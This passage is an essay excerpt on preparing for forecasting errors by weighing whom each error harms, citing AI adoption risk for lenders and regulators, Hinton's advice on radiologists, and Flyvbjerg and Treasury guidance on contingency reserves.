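Which forecasting error to prepare for depends on whom it would harm. A lender who finances data centres loses most if customers pay for AI later than expected, so he should check whether the loan is safe if adoption is slow, while a regulator should check whether she could cope with fast adoption. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists didn't account for the unequal harm from the two errors. Training a few too many radiologists would have wasted some money, but training too few leaves patients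 waiting, and it takes more than a decade to train a replacement.

Preparation can also go too far. Flyvbjerg warned that contractors may spend a reserve simply because it exists, and recommended tight contracts to prevent this. The Treasury tells departments to use the contingency sum to estimate how large a reserve they may need. It says they should typically not give the sum to the project, because the government insures itself.
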